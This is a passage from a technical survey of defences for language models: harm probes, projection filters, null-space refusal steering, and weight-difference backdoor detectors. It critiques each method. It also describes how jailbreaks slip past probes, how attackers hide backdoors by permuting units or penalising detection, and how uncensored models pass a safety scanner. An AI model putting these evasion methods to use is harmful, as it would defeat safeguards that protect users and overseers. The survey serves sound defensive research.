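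Centring the activations, or subtracting their mean, also affects the measure. Ponkshe and colleagues do not mention doing this in their account of the activation experiment. If they did not, a mean common to all prompts could have inflated the overlap. If every activation in the example had an extra component of length 50 in a fifth direction, that component would contribute 2,500 to the average squared length, or 89% of the total. At any η below 0.89, the leading subspace would then be that one direction, and the overlap would be 1 for any prompts. A common mean cannot fully explain the large overlaps, because in some models the overlap became large only at higher values of η. Centring each data set separately would remove the common mean, but it would also remove the gap between the groups' means, which a detector uses.

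In real data, overlap predicts little about how well harmful prompts can be detected. Llorente-Saguer measured the angle between the first principal components of harmful and benign prompts and found 39° in Llama-3.2 and 78° in Qwen3.5. For single directions, the overlap is the squared cosine of the angle, so it was about 0.60 in Llama-3.2 and 0.04 in Qwen3.5. Yet the difference of means detected harmful prompts about equally well in both families.

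### Classifying, describing and removing

Much of the disagreement comes from using "safety subspace" for different things.

| Property | How to test it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| A direction separates harmful from benign prompts | AUROC on new prompts | Strong for direct requests, weaker for jailbreaks and implicit harm |
| Harmful prompts vary mostly within a subspace of their own | Overlap with the main subspace of benign prompts | Mostly negative |
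| Developers can remove a subspace without losing anything else | Harmfulness and utility after removal | Negative for weights, inconclusive for activations |

A detector needs only the property in the first row. The harm direction in the worked example has that property, but it accounts for only 0.03% of the variance within each group. Whether a developer could safely remove the direction depends on what later layers use it for, which cannot be determined from the positions of the activations.

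Ponkshe and colleagues partly accept this distinction. They write that their findings are compatible with steering, and that they are arguing against the stronger idea of a stable subspace that encodes only safety. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct*, without the word "linearly". Its abstract said subspaces that amplify safe behaviour also amplify unsafe behaviour, while the later abstract says they also amplify useful behaviour. The sentence about linear separability still claims more than the experiments support.

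Single directions can be quite separate from one another. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that in GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model, harmful and harmless requests were about five standard deviations apart along the harm direction. The cosine between this direction and the refusal direction was only 0.16.

A probe can also classify well while ignoring most of the difference between the groups. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, examined probes on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each probe first reduces the last token's activation to 64 numbers, so it responds only to changes within a 64-dimensional subspace. If P is the projector onto that subspace, the share of a direction v that the probe can detect is

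‖Pv‖² / ‖v‖²

This share was only 9 to 13% for the difference between the harmful and benign means, yet the probes caught about 95% of plainly worded harmful requests. They caught 64 to 87% of the same requests inside jailbreak templates. The share was 2.4 to 3.5% for the direction from benign prompts to the missed jailbreaks, not much above the 1.6% expected for a random 64-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space.

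Adding dimensions did not reliably improve jailbreak detection. When Doda widened the probes from 64 to 1,024 dimensions, the detection rate rose from 72 to 78% in Llama, stayed at about 87% in Mistral and fell from 64 to 56% in OLMo3. Even a random subspace of 1,024 dimensions would contain about a quarter of the missed direction, so the wider probes probably had access to the signal, but training on plain requests did not reward using it.

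The information was easier to extract from the whole prompt. Doda applied PCA to the activations at all token positions and found that the 64 components kept held 12 to 34% of the direction to the missed jailbreaks. A model of how these components change from token to token caught 90 to 95% of these jailbreaks, with false alarms on 6 to 15% of XSTest prompts. This model was trained only on plain harmful and benign prompts, so the gain came from the choice of subspace and of where the activations were read, rather than from labelled jailbreaks.

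### Danger or wording?

Even a direction that classifies well may have little to do with danger. In an informal experiment posted on an online forum, one researcher computed a refusal direction from 15 pairs of phrases, such as "I can't" and "Of course". Each of the 20 test sets had a harmful command, a harmless command, a harmful statement and a harmless statement. One set contained requests for tutorials on making a bomb and a candle, along with statements describing bombs and candles.

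Across nine models, the form of the sentence affected the score far more than its content did. The average partial η², which compares the variation due to one factor with the unexplained variation, was 0.64 for form and 0.08 for content. In 77% of the sets, the harmless version scored higher than the harmful one.

The result applies more to this particular direction than to refusal directions in general. The researcher used stock phrases, whereas Arditi and colleagues used instructions. The stock phrases differ in grammar as well as attitude, so it is not surprising that the direction follows grammar.

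The researcher then tried to isolate content by applying PCA to the differences between 20 harmful commands and their harmless counterparts. The new direction did even worse, with a partial η² of 0.006 for content and 0.61 for form. The use of PCA is a more likely explanation than the post's suggestion that models may not encode harmfulness linearly. With only 20 pairs and hundreds or thousands of dimensions, a difference of means would almost certainly separate the sentences used to compute it. PCA may instead have picked up the subject of each pair, such as chemistry or software.

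The experiment still matters because Llorente-Saguer's optimised direction may also partly reflect sentence form. Matched sentences like the bomb and candle set can test for this directly, but 20 sets are too few to measure performance at a 1% false-positive rate.

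## Filtering and steering activations by projection

A detector can only flag or block a prompt. Developers can also use a projection to change activations while the model runs, so that attacks lose their effect and ordinary prompts get the same answers as before. A filter keeps the part of each activation that lies in a trusted subspace and drops the rest. Null-space steering acts only on the part outside the benign subspace.

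Suppose benign activations lie in the x–y plane of a three-dimensional space, and an attack produces h = (4, 1, 2). A filter replaces h with its projection onto that plane, Ph = (4, 1, 0). Steering computes the residual, h − Ph = (0, 0, 2), and adds to h a vector that makes the model refuse, scaled by the size of the residual. Both methods leave a benign activation such as (5, 2, 0) unchanged because its residual is zero.

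### The Marchenko–Pastur bulk

*EigenShield* (Darabi, Naik and colleagues, 2026) uses random matrix theory, which describes the eigenvalues of large random matrices, to find directions for its filter that carry more than noise. The filter works on embeddings, the vectors that represent an input as it enters the model.

Even when noise has the same variance σ² in every direction, the eigenvalues of its sample covariance differ widely. With p dimensions, n samples and c = p/n, the non-zero eigenvalues fill the Marchenko–Pastur bulk, a band from σ²(1 − √c)² to σ²(1 + √c)². For 4,096 dimensions and 1,024 samples, c = 4, so with σ² = 1 the bulk runs from 1 to 9. The other 3,072 eigenvalues are zero, because 1,024 points cannot vary in more than 1,024 directions. A direction with a sample variance of 8 may therefore be pure noise with a true variance of 1.

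A signal direction leaves the bulk only if its true variance, counting signal and noise together, exceeds σ²(1 + √c), which is 3 in this example. If β is the true variance divided by σ², the sample eigenvalue then approaches

σ²(β + cβ/(β − 1))

At β = 3 this gives 3 + 12/2 = 9, which is the upper edge of the bulk. Another standard result is that the squared cosine between the sample eigenvector and the true direction approaches (1 − c/s²)/(1 + c/s), where s = β − 1.

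| True variance | Sample eigenvalue | Squared cosine with the true direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Inside the bulk | 0 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 14.4 | 0.66 |
| 50 | 54.1 | 0.92 |

A direction's variance can therefore lie above the bulk even when the direction is poorly estimated. With a true variance of 10, the estimate is about 36° from the true direction. In simulations, Darabi and colleagues found a squared cosine above 0.95 once the true variance exceeded the upper edge by 20%. For c = 4, the formula gives only 0.68 at that margin, and reaching 0.95 would require about 200 samples per dimension.

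The theory also assumes that noise has the same variance in every direction. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so an eigenvalue above the edge may reflect ordinary benign variation.

### How EigenShield chooses directions

EigenShield does not trust every direction that leaves the bulk. It also looks for stable ones, using a score that an earlier version of the paper by Darabi, Naik and colleagues (2025) defines in full for images:

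1. Take the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues lie above the bulk as candidates.
2. For each candidate, train a small generative model to reconstruct image features from projections onto that direction. Do this ten times, holding out a different tenth of the data each time, and measure the mismatch between real and reconstructed features.
3. Subtract the 10th percentile of the ten mismatches from their median. A small difference counts as stable.
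4. Keep the most stable 75% of candidates, and set a threshold τ at the smallest eigenvalue among them.
5. For each new input, compute its own eigenvectors, keep those with eigenvalues above τ, and project the embedding onto them.

Darabi and colleagues call the kept directions causal, but they acknowledge that the procedure does not test cause and effect. The score in step 3 measures consistency, so a direction that reconstructs images equally badly all ten times counts as perfectly stable.

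Step 5 also undoes much of the selection. Suppose four candidates have eigenvalues of 40, 30, 20 and 12, and only the second is unstable. The threshold is then 12, so a direction from a new input with an eigenvalue of 30 passes, even if it matches the unstable candidate. A strong perturbation could also create a direction with a large enough eigenvalue to pass, because the eigenvectors are computed from the input under attack.

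In one experiment, Darabi and colleagues raised the share of candidate directions they kept from 50% to 90%, and attack success tended to fall. This is hard to explain if the method works by filtering out the perturbation, because keeping more directions should then have let more of it through.

### EigenShield's results and theorems

The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded in the main tests.

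| Model | No defence | Best competing defence | EigenShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82.3 | 25.5 | 5.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.6 | 16.5 | 4.2 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 81.6 | 24.7 | 19.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 37.2 | 22.7 | 20.4 |

The first two are text models, and the others also take images. EigenShield's advantage over other defences was much larger for text. On Llama, it also reduced the success rates of three automated attack methods from 86–90% to 17–21%. Darabi and colleagues describe these attacks as adaptive, but do not say that they optimised them with the filter in place.

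Earlier PCA defences show why it matters to test a defence against attacks designed to defeat it. In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed detecting adversarial images by their unusually large components along low-variance directions. In 2017, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal proposed projecting images onto the leading components before classifying them. Carlini and Wagner defeated both defences with such attacks later that year.

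EigenShield's theorems guarantee little against such an attacker because they assume most of what a defender would want to prove. For example, the theorem on noise removal assumes that the perturbation δ an attack adds to an embedding is orthogonal to the kept subspace, which is the only case in which the filter removes δ completely.

The theorems are also inconsistent about whether attacks produce large eigenvalues. The first assumes that adversarial directions stay below a threshold set at the edge of the bulk, which is 9 in the example above. This threshold is correct for sample eigenvalues but not for true variances. An adversarial direction with a signal variance of 5 satisfies the assumption, but its true variance of 6 gives a sample eigenvalue of 10.8, outside the bulk.

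The second theorem keeps the conditions of the first but also requires adversarial directions to exceed the threshold. No attack can satisfy both the original conditions and the new one. Under these conditions, the theorem states that the estimated trusted and adversarial subspaces become orthogonal as the data grow. Eigenvectors of a single covariance matrix are orthogonal anyway, so this result provides no information about the attack.

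Darabi and colleagues simulated what happens when the orthogonality assumption fails. They varied the smallest angle between the trusted and adversarial subspaces, using an attack that succeeded 80% of the time without a defence.

| Angle | Share of the perturbation's length kept, cos φ | Attack success after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 5% |
| 60° | 0.50 | 20% |
| 30° | 0.87 | 45% |

The middle column applies to a perturbation that lies along the closest adversarial direction.

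Many jailbreaks also aren't well described as small perturbations. An attacker who wraps a request in a story changes the meaning of the whole prompt, so there is no clean embedding to recover. The theory therefore doesn't explain why EigenShield worked against such prompts.

### Toxicity and lost meaning

One possible explanation is that the filter damages the prompt. Darabi and colleagues measured attack success with Perspective API, an automatic classifier that scores text for toxicity, threats and similar properties. If a filter garbled a harmful request and the model replied with harmless nonsense, the attack would count as a failure.

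For clean inputs, Darabi and colleagues report only toxicity scores, which EigenShield lowered by 0 to 2 points. They conclude that it preserves benign meaning, but a model that lost the meaning of every prompt could produce the same result. Ruling this out requires testing whether the model still answers ordinary questions correctly.

These inputs may not all have been clean. The 2026 paper presents the numbers for the four image-and-text models as toxicity reductions on clean data, but they match the reductions in attack success that Darabi and colleagues reported in 2025 for a test that combined clean images with adversarial text.

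A filter that keeps only high-variance directions could also remove a harm direction if prompts vary little along it. The model would then lose the information it needs to recognise harm.

### Removing the leading component, and sparse directions

High variance is not always a reason to trust a direction. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, remove the direction that EigenShield would be most likely to keep. Their method, PURE, stacks the final-layer vectors of a sentence's tokens as the rows of a matrix X, finds the top right singular vector v, and replaces X with

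X − (Xv)vᵀ

For two tokens with vectors (5, 1) and (5, −1), v points along the x-axis, and projecting out v leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). This removes the part the tokens share and keeps the difference between them. PURE computes a new v for every sentence, so it does not need a reference set of clean data.

The aim is to spread variation more evenly over the remaining directions. Wang, Xiao and colleagues hypothesise that attackers use dominant directions to move an input across a decision boundary with small changes, such as swapping a word for a synonym. On eight data sets for tasks such as sentiment analysis and paraphrase detection, they report better resistance to attacks on most tasks and similar accuracy on unaltered text. Accuracy fell sharply when they removed more than one component.

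PURE and EigenShield can both help, although they treat the top component in opposite ways. In PURE, Wang, Xiao and colleagues fine-tune the model with the component removed, so it can learn to classify without it, whereas EigenShield changes the input and leaves the model fixed. PURE also protects classifiers from misreading altered text and was not designed to stop harmful requests.

Sparse PCA requires each direction to use only a few coordinates. This lowers κ, which Awasthi and colleagues use to measure how far small changes to every coordinate can move a projection. For a direction spread evenly over 784 pixels, κ is 28, compared with 7 for one spread evenly over 49 pixels, so the same attack can move the second projection only a quarter as far. Attacks can still affect sparse directions. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) compares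 standard and sparse PCA as the first stage of an image classifier. Accuracy fell more slowly with sparse PCA as attacks grew stronger.

### AlphaSteer's null-space constraint

Steering a model towards refusal usually means adding a fixed refusal vector r to its activations, which also makes it refuse benign prompts. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replace the fixed vector with one that depends on the activation:

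h′ = h + λGh

The number λ sets the strength, and G is a matrix to be learned. Ideally, Gh is zero for benign activations and equals r for malicious ones.

Let P project onto the subspace that benign activations occupy. Any h in that subspace has no residual, so if G has the form

G = B(I − P)

then Gh = 0 for all such activations, whatever B is. The rows of G then lie in the null space of the benign data, the set of vectors at right angles to every benign activation.

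The matrix B can therefore serve the other goal without affecting benign activations. Let the columns of H be malicious activations, and let every column of R be r. Sheng and colleagues choose B to minimise

‖B(I − P)H − R‖² + α‖B(I − P)‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries and α discourages large weights. This is ridge regression, which has an exact solution, so fitting AlphaSteer to Llama-3.1-8B took 90 seconds.

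Sheng and colleagues treat G as a full matrix, but the solution is simpler than that. Because every column of R is the same vector, it has the form G = rwᵀ, where w is a single vector at right angles to the benign subspace. The update becomes

h′ = h + λ(w·h)r

AlphaSteer is thus a linear harm detector that uses only the residual, and its score sets the strength of the refusal vector. Each layer would need only w and r instead of a matrix with nearly 17 million entries.

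In the opening example, a malicious activation with the residual (0, 0, 2) should receive the full refusal vector. If we ignore the α term, w = (0, 0, 1/2).

| Activation | w·h | Change at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, (4, 1, 2) | 1 | r |
| Benign, (5, 2, 0) | 0 | None |
| Benign with a small residual, (5, 2, 0.1) | 0.05 | 0.05r |
| Disguised attack, (4, 1, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0.2r |

### Why benign activations move slightly

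The guarantee is exact only if benign activations leave some directions empty. Sheng and colleagues used about 14,000 benign prompts, far more than the 4,096 dimensions of Llama's activations, so the activations will normally vary at least slightly in every direction. They therefore treat the 60% of directions with the smallest eigenvalues as empty, which leaves 1,638 protected directions for Llama.

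The protected directions held 95.9 to 99.3% of the squared length of benign test activations, depending on the layer. The residual was therefore about 8 to 20% of an activation's length, small enough that benign activations barely moved in the paper's plots. Sheng and colleagues did not subtract the mean before finding the directions, so the high coverage may partly come from a component that all prompts share, including malicious ones.

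Coverage also depends on having enough benign data. With 3,000 benign prompts instead of 14,000, Llama's utility score, an average over four benchmarks, fell from 67.3 to 52.9, and it fell further with 1,000. The activations from a sample of 1,000 prompts have no component along thousands of directions, so the constraint can hold exactly for those prompts. But new benign prompts do have components along those directions, and AlphaSteer treats those components as signs of harm.

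The benign data does not have to include every topic. When Sheng and colleagues removed all maths problems from it, accuracy on grade-school maths stayed at 84% for Llama and fell from 95% to 91% for Qwen.

### Safety and utility with AlphaSteer

Sheng and colleagues tested seven kinds of jailbreak that did not appear in the training data, each built from 100 harmful questions. The table's safety figures are averages of the paper's results for the seven attacks. The utility score averages the rate at which a model answers safe XSTest questions, its win rate on general instructions, and its accuracy on two sets of maths problems.

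| Model and defence | Jailbreaks refused | Utility score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 49.4% | 67.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fixed refusal vector | 100% | 29.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaSteer | 92.7% | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 20.6% | 77.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fixed refusal vector | 100% | 19.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlphaSteer | 97.3% | 75.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, none | 24.7% | 63.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, fixed refusal vector | 99.4% | 2.4 |
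| Gemma-2-9B, AlphaSteer | 98.1% | 62.4 |

AlphaSteer kept most of the safety gain and nearly all of the utility. Each maths score is based on only 100 questions, so the small changes in utility may be due to chance.

A comparison with CAST, an earlier method, shows why the benign constraint is useful. CAST adds a refusal vector when an activation's similarity to a learned direction crosses a threshold. Most maths problems fell on the harmful side of that threshold, and all three models scored zero on both maths benchmarks under CAST.

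These tests also provide better evidence than EigenShield's because they measure usefulness directly and use a stricter definition of safety. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether each answer to a jailbreak was a refusal. When undefended Llama answered requests written in cipher, GPT-4o counted none of the answers as refusals, but the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 rated all of them safe. Answers also need to be checked for sense. When asked to explain the rules of kickball, a model steered by one of the competing methods produced a fragment of database code, which is not the kind of text a toxicity classifier is designed to flag.

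AlphaSteer still depends heavily on the steering strength λ. Against one attack that reorders the characters within words, Llama refused no requests at λ = 0.4, 18% at 0.45 and 84% at 0.5, the value used in the main tests. Sheng and colleagues also used gradients from the steered model to search for an adversarial suffix. After 200 steps, the model refused 95.5% of requests, compared with 79.5% with a fixed refusal vector and 57.5% with no defence. A longer search, or one aimed directly at keeping w·h low, would be a harder test.

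### NullSteer for images and text

*Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same constraint to models that accept images. Its method, NullSteer, learns from adversarial images, whose pixels an attacker has adjusted to make a model comply with harmful requests. The table shows attack success when the attacker could change pixels without limit. ASTRA is an earlier steering method without the null-space constraint.

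| Model | No defence | ASTRA | NullSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 53.6% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2-VL | 76.4% | 15.5% | 13.3% |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 53.6% | 12.4% | 10.3% |

ASTRA had already achieved most of the improvement over no defence. The test set had 110 harmful prompts, so a difference of two percentage points is about two prompts. On MM-Vet, a test of image understanding, NullSteer changed the models' scores by between −1.4 and +1.7 points. An attacker who knew the defence and optimised images against it succeeded 19.3% of the time on MiniGPT-4, compared with 49.1% with no defence.

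NullSteer also adds a term to AlphaSteer's objective. For each malicious image, Zhu and colleagues mask the most influential parts and record how the activation changes. With these changes as the columns of V, the new term is

β‖B(I − P)H − V‖²

The term's stated purpose is to discourage movement along harmful directions, but minimising it brings the steering vectors closer to V, which is supposed to represent harm. With β = 1, the best target is halfway between refusal and V. The printed solution also does not minimise the printed objective, because it leaves out a factor of 1 + β. Adding the term nevertheless lowered attack success on MiniGPT-4 from 8.4% to 7.3%, so the code may differ from the formula.

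Zhu and colleagues also report that NullSteer's utility stopped improving at about eight benign activations. This is puzzling because eight activations span at most eight directions, so the null-space constraint protects only a tiny part of the activation space. AlphaSteer lost 14 points of utility even with 3,000 benign prompts. Something other than the constraint probably preserves most of NullSteer's utility, such as the small size of the steering vectors for ordinary images.

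### Removing a toxic subspace from the weights

A developer can also make the change permanent by editing the model's weights. *Projecting Out the Malice* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes GLOSS, which looks for a toxic subspace shared across layers and removes it from the feed-forward (MLP) weights. Earlier methods removed individual vectors associated with toxic text, but combinations of the remaining vectors could reproduce them.

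For example, suppose a layer can write the vectors (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1) to the residual stream, and the first one produces toxic text. Deleting that vector is not enough, because the other two sum to (2, 0), which points in the same direction. Projecting the x direction out of all three vectors gives (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and no combination of these has an x component. Other parts of the network, such as attention, could still write in that direction.

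Duan and colleagues report that GLOSS detoxifies models including Qwen3 better than earlier methods do, while preserving general abilities and avoiding large-scale retraining. GLOSS carries the opposite risk to a filter based on benign data, because it also removes any useful information in the toxic subspace. When Ponkshe and colleagues removed candidate safety subspaces, maths ability declined in this way, so GLOSS needs testing on a wide range of skills.

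### Harmful signals inside the benign subspace

Filters and null-space steering share a blind spot. Suppose an attack adds δ to a benign activation h, and P projects onto the subspace that the defence treats as benign or protects from change.

- **Filter:** P(h + δ) = Ph + Pδ. The output still contains Pδ.
- **Steering:** w is at right angles to the subspace, so w·(h + δ) = w·h + w·(I − P)δ. The score ignores Pδ, and the steering leaves it in place.

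If δ lies entirely within the benign subspace, a filter does not remove it and null-space steering does not respond to it, even with more data or a better optimiser.

In AlphaSteer, Sheng and colleagues varied the share of directions they treated as empty in Llama and found that protecting too many directions has a drawback.

| Directions treated as empty | Jailbreaks refused | Utility score |
|---|---|---|
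| 10% | 81.9% | 67.4 |
| 30% | 92.4% | 67.3 |
| 60% | 92.7% | 67.3 |
| 90% | 97.9% | 63.4 |
| 99% | 98.9% | 42.1 |

When only 10% of directions were treated as empty, the model refused 63% of prompts from one attack, which disguises requests as tasks such as completing code, compared with 100% at the default setting. Much of what distinguished those prompts from benign ones must have been in the directions that the 10% setting protected.

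The overlap may be large in other models too. Fang and colleagues studied traffic that was nearly all benign and found that the top ten directions contained most of the difference between the malicious and benign means.

Steering can still work when only a small part of a malicious activation lies outside the benign subspace, provided benign activations have even less there. But a smaller malicious residual requires a larger w, which also magnifies the benign residuals. If the malicious residual in the opening example were 0.2 instead of 2, w would be (0, 0, 5), and the benign activation (5, 2, 0.1) would receive half of the refusal vector.

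## Fine-tuned models: reading the weight change and rechecking the detector

Anyone can download an open-weight model, fine-tune it and publish the result, usually without releasing the training data. Fine-tuning may have planted a backdoor or weakened the model's safety training, and a harm detector fitted to the original model may no longer work on the new one. A developer who has the original weights can subtract them from the fine-tuned weights and look for the new behaviour in the difference.

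### How WeightWatch works

*Watch the Weights*, by Ziqian Zhong and Aditi Raghunathan, introduced a method called WeightWatch in 2025. It has four steps:

1. In each layer, take the two matrices that write to the residual stream, one at the end of the attention block and one at the end of the MLP. Subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's: ΔW = W_post − W_base.
2. Apply SVD, which gives ΔW = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, and keep the 20 vectors uᵢ with the largest singular values.
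3. Run ordinary prompts through the fine-tuned model. For each uᵢ, record the lowest and highest cosine between uᵢ and any token's activation.
4. Flag a new input if any token's cosine falls more than 0.01 outside the recorded range.

If m is the input to a weight matrix, fine-tuning makes the layer add an extra ΔWm = Σ σᵢ(vᵢ·m)uᵢ to the residual stream. Each vᵢ is an input direction that the change responds to, and uᵢ is the direction it writes in response. Suppose fine-tuning adds 6 and 8 to the second row of a 2 × 2 matrix and leaves the first row alone. Then σ = 10, u = (0, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8). The input (3, 4) adds (0, 50) to the residual stream, while (4, −3) adds nothing. If ordinary tokens have cosines between −0.1 and 0.2 with u, the detector flags a token with a cosine of 0.5.

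The defender needs no examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour, because the attacker's training examples have already shaped ΔW. Zhong and Raghunathan show that when gradient descent repeatedly fits one input vector v, it changes the matrix by a column vector times vᵀ, so the change has only one non-zero singular value. Many training examples with the same trigger should produce a similarly concentrated change. The spectral signatures method also uses singular vectors, but it requires the poisoned training set.

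The defender still needs ordinary prompts to set the ranges. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that the monitor cannot flag a behaviour until it occurs in the traffic.

After n − 1 ordinary prompts, the next one has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false-positive rate is therefore at most 2t/n. WeightWatch skips the last three layers, so a 32-layer model has 29 × 2 × 20 = 1,160 directions, and after 45,000 prompts the bound is about 5%. WeightWatch also keeps separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's, which doubles the bound. The measured rates were much lower, probably because one unusual prompt often sets new extremes along many directions at once. The bound holds only if new users write the same kinds of prompts as earlier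 ones.

### Why PCA misses a rare trigger

Zhong and Raghunathan compared this approach with PCA on a model that refuses harmful requests unless they contain a trigger. PCA on the activations separated triggered prompts from the rest when the data included 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included only three.

The covariance formula explains the difference. If the other prompts are 313 harmful requests and their harmless counterparts, then with three triggered prompts, the triggered fraction ε and ε(1 − ε) are both about 0.005. With 313 triggered prompts, ε is 1/3 and ε(1 − ε) is 0.22, so the trigger adds about 47 times as much variance. On real chats, which vary more, even 100 triggered prompts among about 1,000 others were too few.

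A single direction from the weight difference separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether or not the request was harmful. It was the twelfth singular vector of an early layer's attention matrix, so a defender who kept only the top few vectors would have missed it. WeightWatch monitors all of them because the weights alone didn't show which one would separate the prompts.

### Results on backdoors and unlearned topics

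The main test covered 13 backdoored models. Five were fine-tuned with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a low-rank addition to each weight matrix. Three had all their weights fine-tuned. In the other five, attackers had poisoned the human feedback used for reinforcement learning.

| Fine-tuning method | Models | Triggered completions flagged | False positives on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|
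| LoRA | 5 | 67–100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| All weights | 3 | 44–100% | 0.76–1.20% |
| Poisoned feedback | 5 | 99–100% | 0.50–0.84% |

In nine of the 13 models, WeightWatch flagged every triggered completion. Its false-positive rates come from ordinary chats, so they don't show how often it would flag harmful requests without a trigger.

The LoRA model with the 67% result had three triggers, including "2024" and "OpenAI". Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that these two words appeared often enough in the ordinary chats to widen the recorded ranges. That explains at most part of the result, because a replication with three rare triggers reached only 70%.

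The low results for fully fine-tuned models may be due to poor training data, which left some of them incoherent. After Zhong and Raghunathan retrained these models on cleaner data, the average share of completions flagged ranged from 93 to 100% across trigger types.

Measuring only how far fine-tuning moves the activations works much less well. One baseline ran each prompt through the base and fine-tuned models and flagged it if the two activations were far apart. At a false-positive rate of at most 2%, it caught between 12 and 97% of triggered prompts in the five models with poisoned feedback, while WeightWatch caught at least 98.7%. In one model, the baseline flagged 72% of harmful prompts *without* the trigger and only 12% of those with it, because safety training had moved the activations further than the backdoor did and the two effects can't be told apart by distance alone.

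WeightWatch can also detect questions about topics that developers have trained a model to forget. It flagged 91% of completions about Harry Potter in one such model and 36% of those about hazardous biology in another. It flagged 95% of answers to harmful requests in a third model, whose training disrupts those answers. False-positive rates were at most 1.8%.

Attackers can use the same directions. When Zhong and Raghunathan removed the flagged components from the activations, the second model recovered 77% of its lost performance on biology questions. In the third model, removing the components raised the success rate of attacks that began the model's answer with a compliant sentence from 0% to 82%.

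None of these directions is specific to harm. In commercial chat models, some responded to marketing copy or requests for image-generation prompts. A flag therefore means an input strongly activates something fine-tuning changed, which may be harmless.

### Hiding a backdoor from weight comparisons

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested weight-difference analysis on five backdoored Qwen models with 4 billion parameters. They translated each uᵢ into the words it makes the model more likely to produce, instead of monitoring traffic. Their best version, which estimates how later layers transform uᵢ, placed a word that identified the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. It still worked when they trained the models to behave like the base model on prompts without the trigger, which hid the backdoors from methods that compare activations or outputs on ordinary text.

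They also found two ways to hide a backdoor from the weight comparison. An attacker can train only the matrices that read from the residual stream, leaving those that write to it unchanged, or can reorder the hidden units of an MLP. If a row of weights changes from (1, 5) to (5, 1) and the units feeding it also swap places, the model computes the same thing, but the difference is (4, −4). Swaps like this across thousands of units hide the real change. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge a similar weakness and note that the unusually large weight difference would reveal the reordering.

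A weight comparison may also reveal the fine-tuning without revealing the backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) ranked every vocabulary token by how strongly the weight change responds to it. The rankings for two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes of one base model had a correlation of 0.78, so most of the raw ranking reflected the base model. After Khilar compared each token's score with its scores in several harmless fine-tunes, the top token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, which were in models with fewer than 500 million parameters. The method failed when the attacker added the detection score to the training loss as a penalty, and the backdoor still worked every time.

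An attacker might also evade detection by spreading the weight change over more directions. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, used LoRA to remove refusal from Llama-3.1-8B. The top two singular directions normally held about 60% of the update's total squared singular values, and removing them restored some refusal. When training penalized this concentration, their share fell to 15%, and removing them restored none. WeightWatch might handle this attack better because it keeps 20 directions per matrix and these LoRA updates have at most 16, but full fine-tuning has no such limit.

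### The Activation-based Model Scanner

Before deploying a model, a developer may want to know whether someone has altered its safety training. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes the Activation-based Model Scanner (AMS), which checks for this by measuring how far apart harmful and benign prompts lie in the model's activations. AMS uses 16 matched pairs of prompts for each of three concepts. In one pair, the harmful prompt is about building an explosive device at home and the benign prompt is about building a birdhouse at home.

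For each concept, AMS computes the difference of means from last-token activations and projects the prompts onto it. The separation is

(μ₊ − μ₋) / s

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average projections of the two groups and s is their pooled standard deviation. AMS tries the layers between 40 and 80% of the way through the network and keeps the one with the largest separation. A model passes above 3.5, gets a warning between 2 and 3.5, and counts as critical below 2.

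Messenger tested 14 models and also measured how often each complied with 20 harmful requests. The table shows separation for the harmful-content concept.

| Models | Separation | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Six instruction-tuned models | 4.55–8.37 | 5–57% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1.39 | 95% |
| Two base models | 0.48–0.69 | 75–88% |
| Two Dolphin models, trained on data without refusals | 1.32–1.38 | 82–95% |
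| Llama-3.1-8B, abliterated | 3.33 | 93% |
| Gemma-2-9B, abliterated | 4.54 | 100% |
| DarkIdol, an uncensored version of Llama-3.1-8B | 5.45 | 97% |

The last two models pass although they comply with nearly everything. AMS has a second check for such cases, which compares a model with a trusted copy. It requires a cosine above 0.8 between their harm directions and a change in separation below 20%. Messenger reports that this check catches the Gemma model, whose cosine fell to 0.70 in some layers. But at the layer AMS selects, the cosine was 0.83 and the separation had changed by about 15%, so the model passes the rule as written. DarkIdol keeps both the separation and the direction of the original model, so neither check detects it.

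### What 14 models can show

Messenger had set the thresholds using the same 14 models, so a fairer test left out each model in turn, recalculated the thresholds from the other 13, and classified the one left out. This classified 10 of the 14 correctly (71%). Two of the four errors count as errors only because of how the models were labeled. AMS rated Mistral critical although its label was "instruction-tuned", and it rated the abliterated Llama critical instead of warning. Both models complied with over 90% of the harmful requests, so AMS was arguably right.

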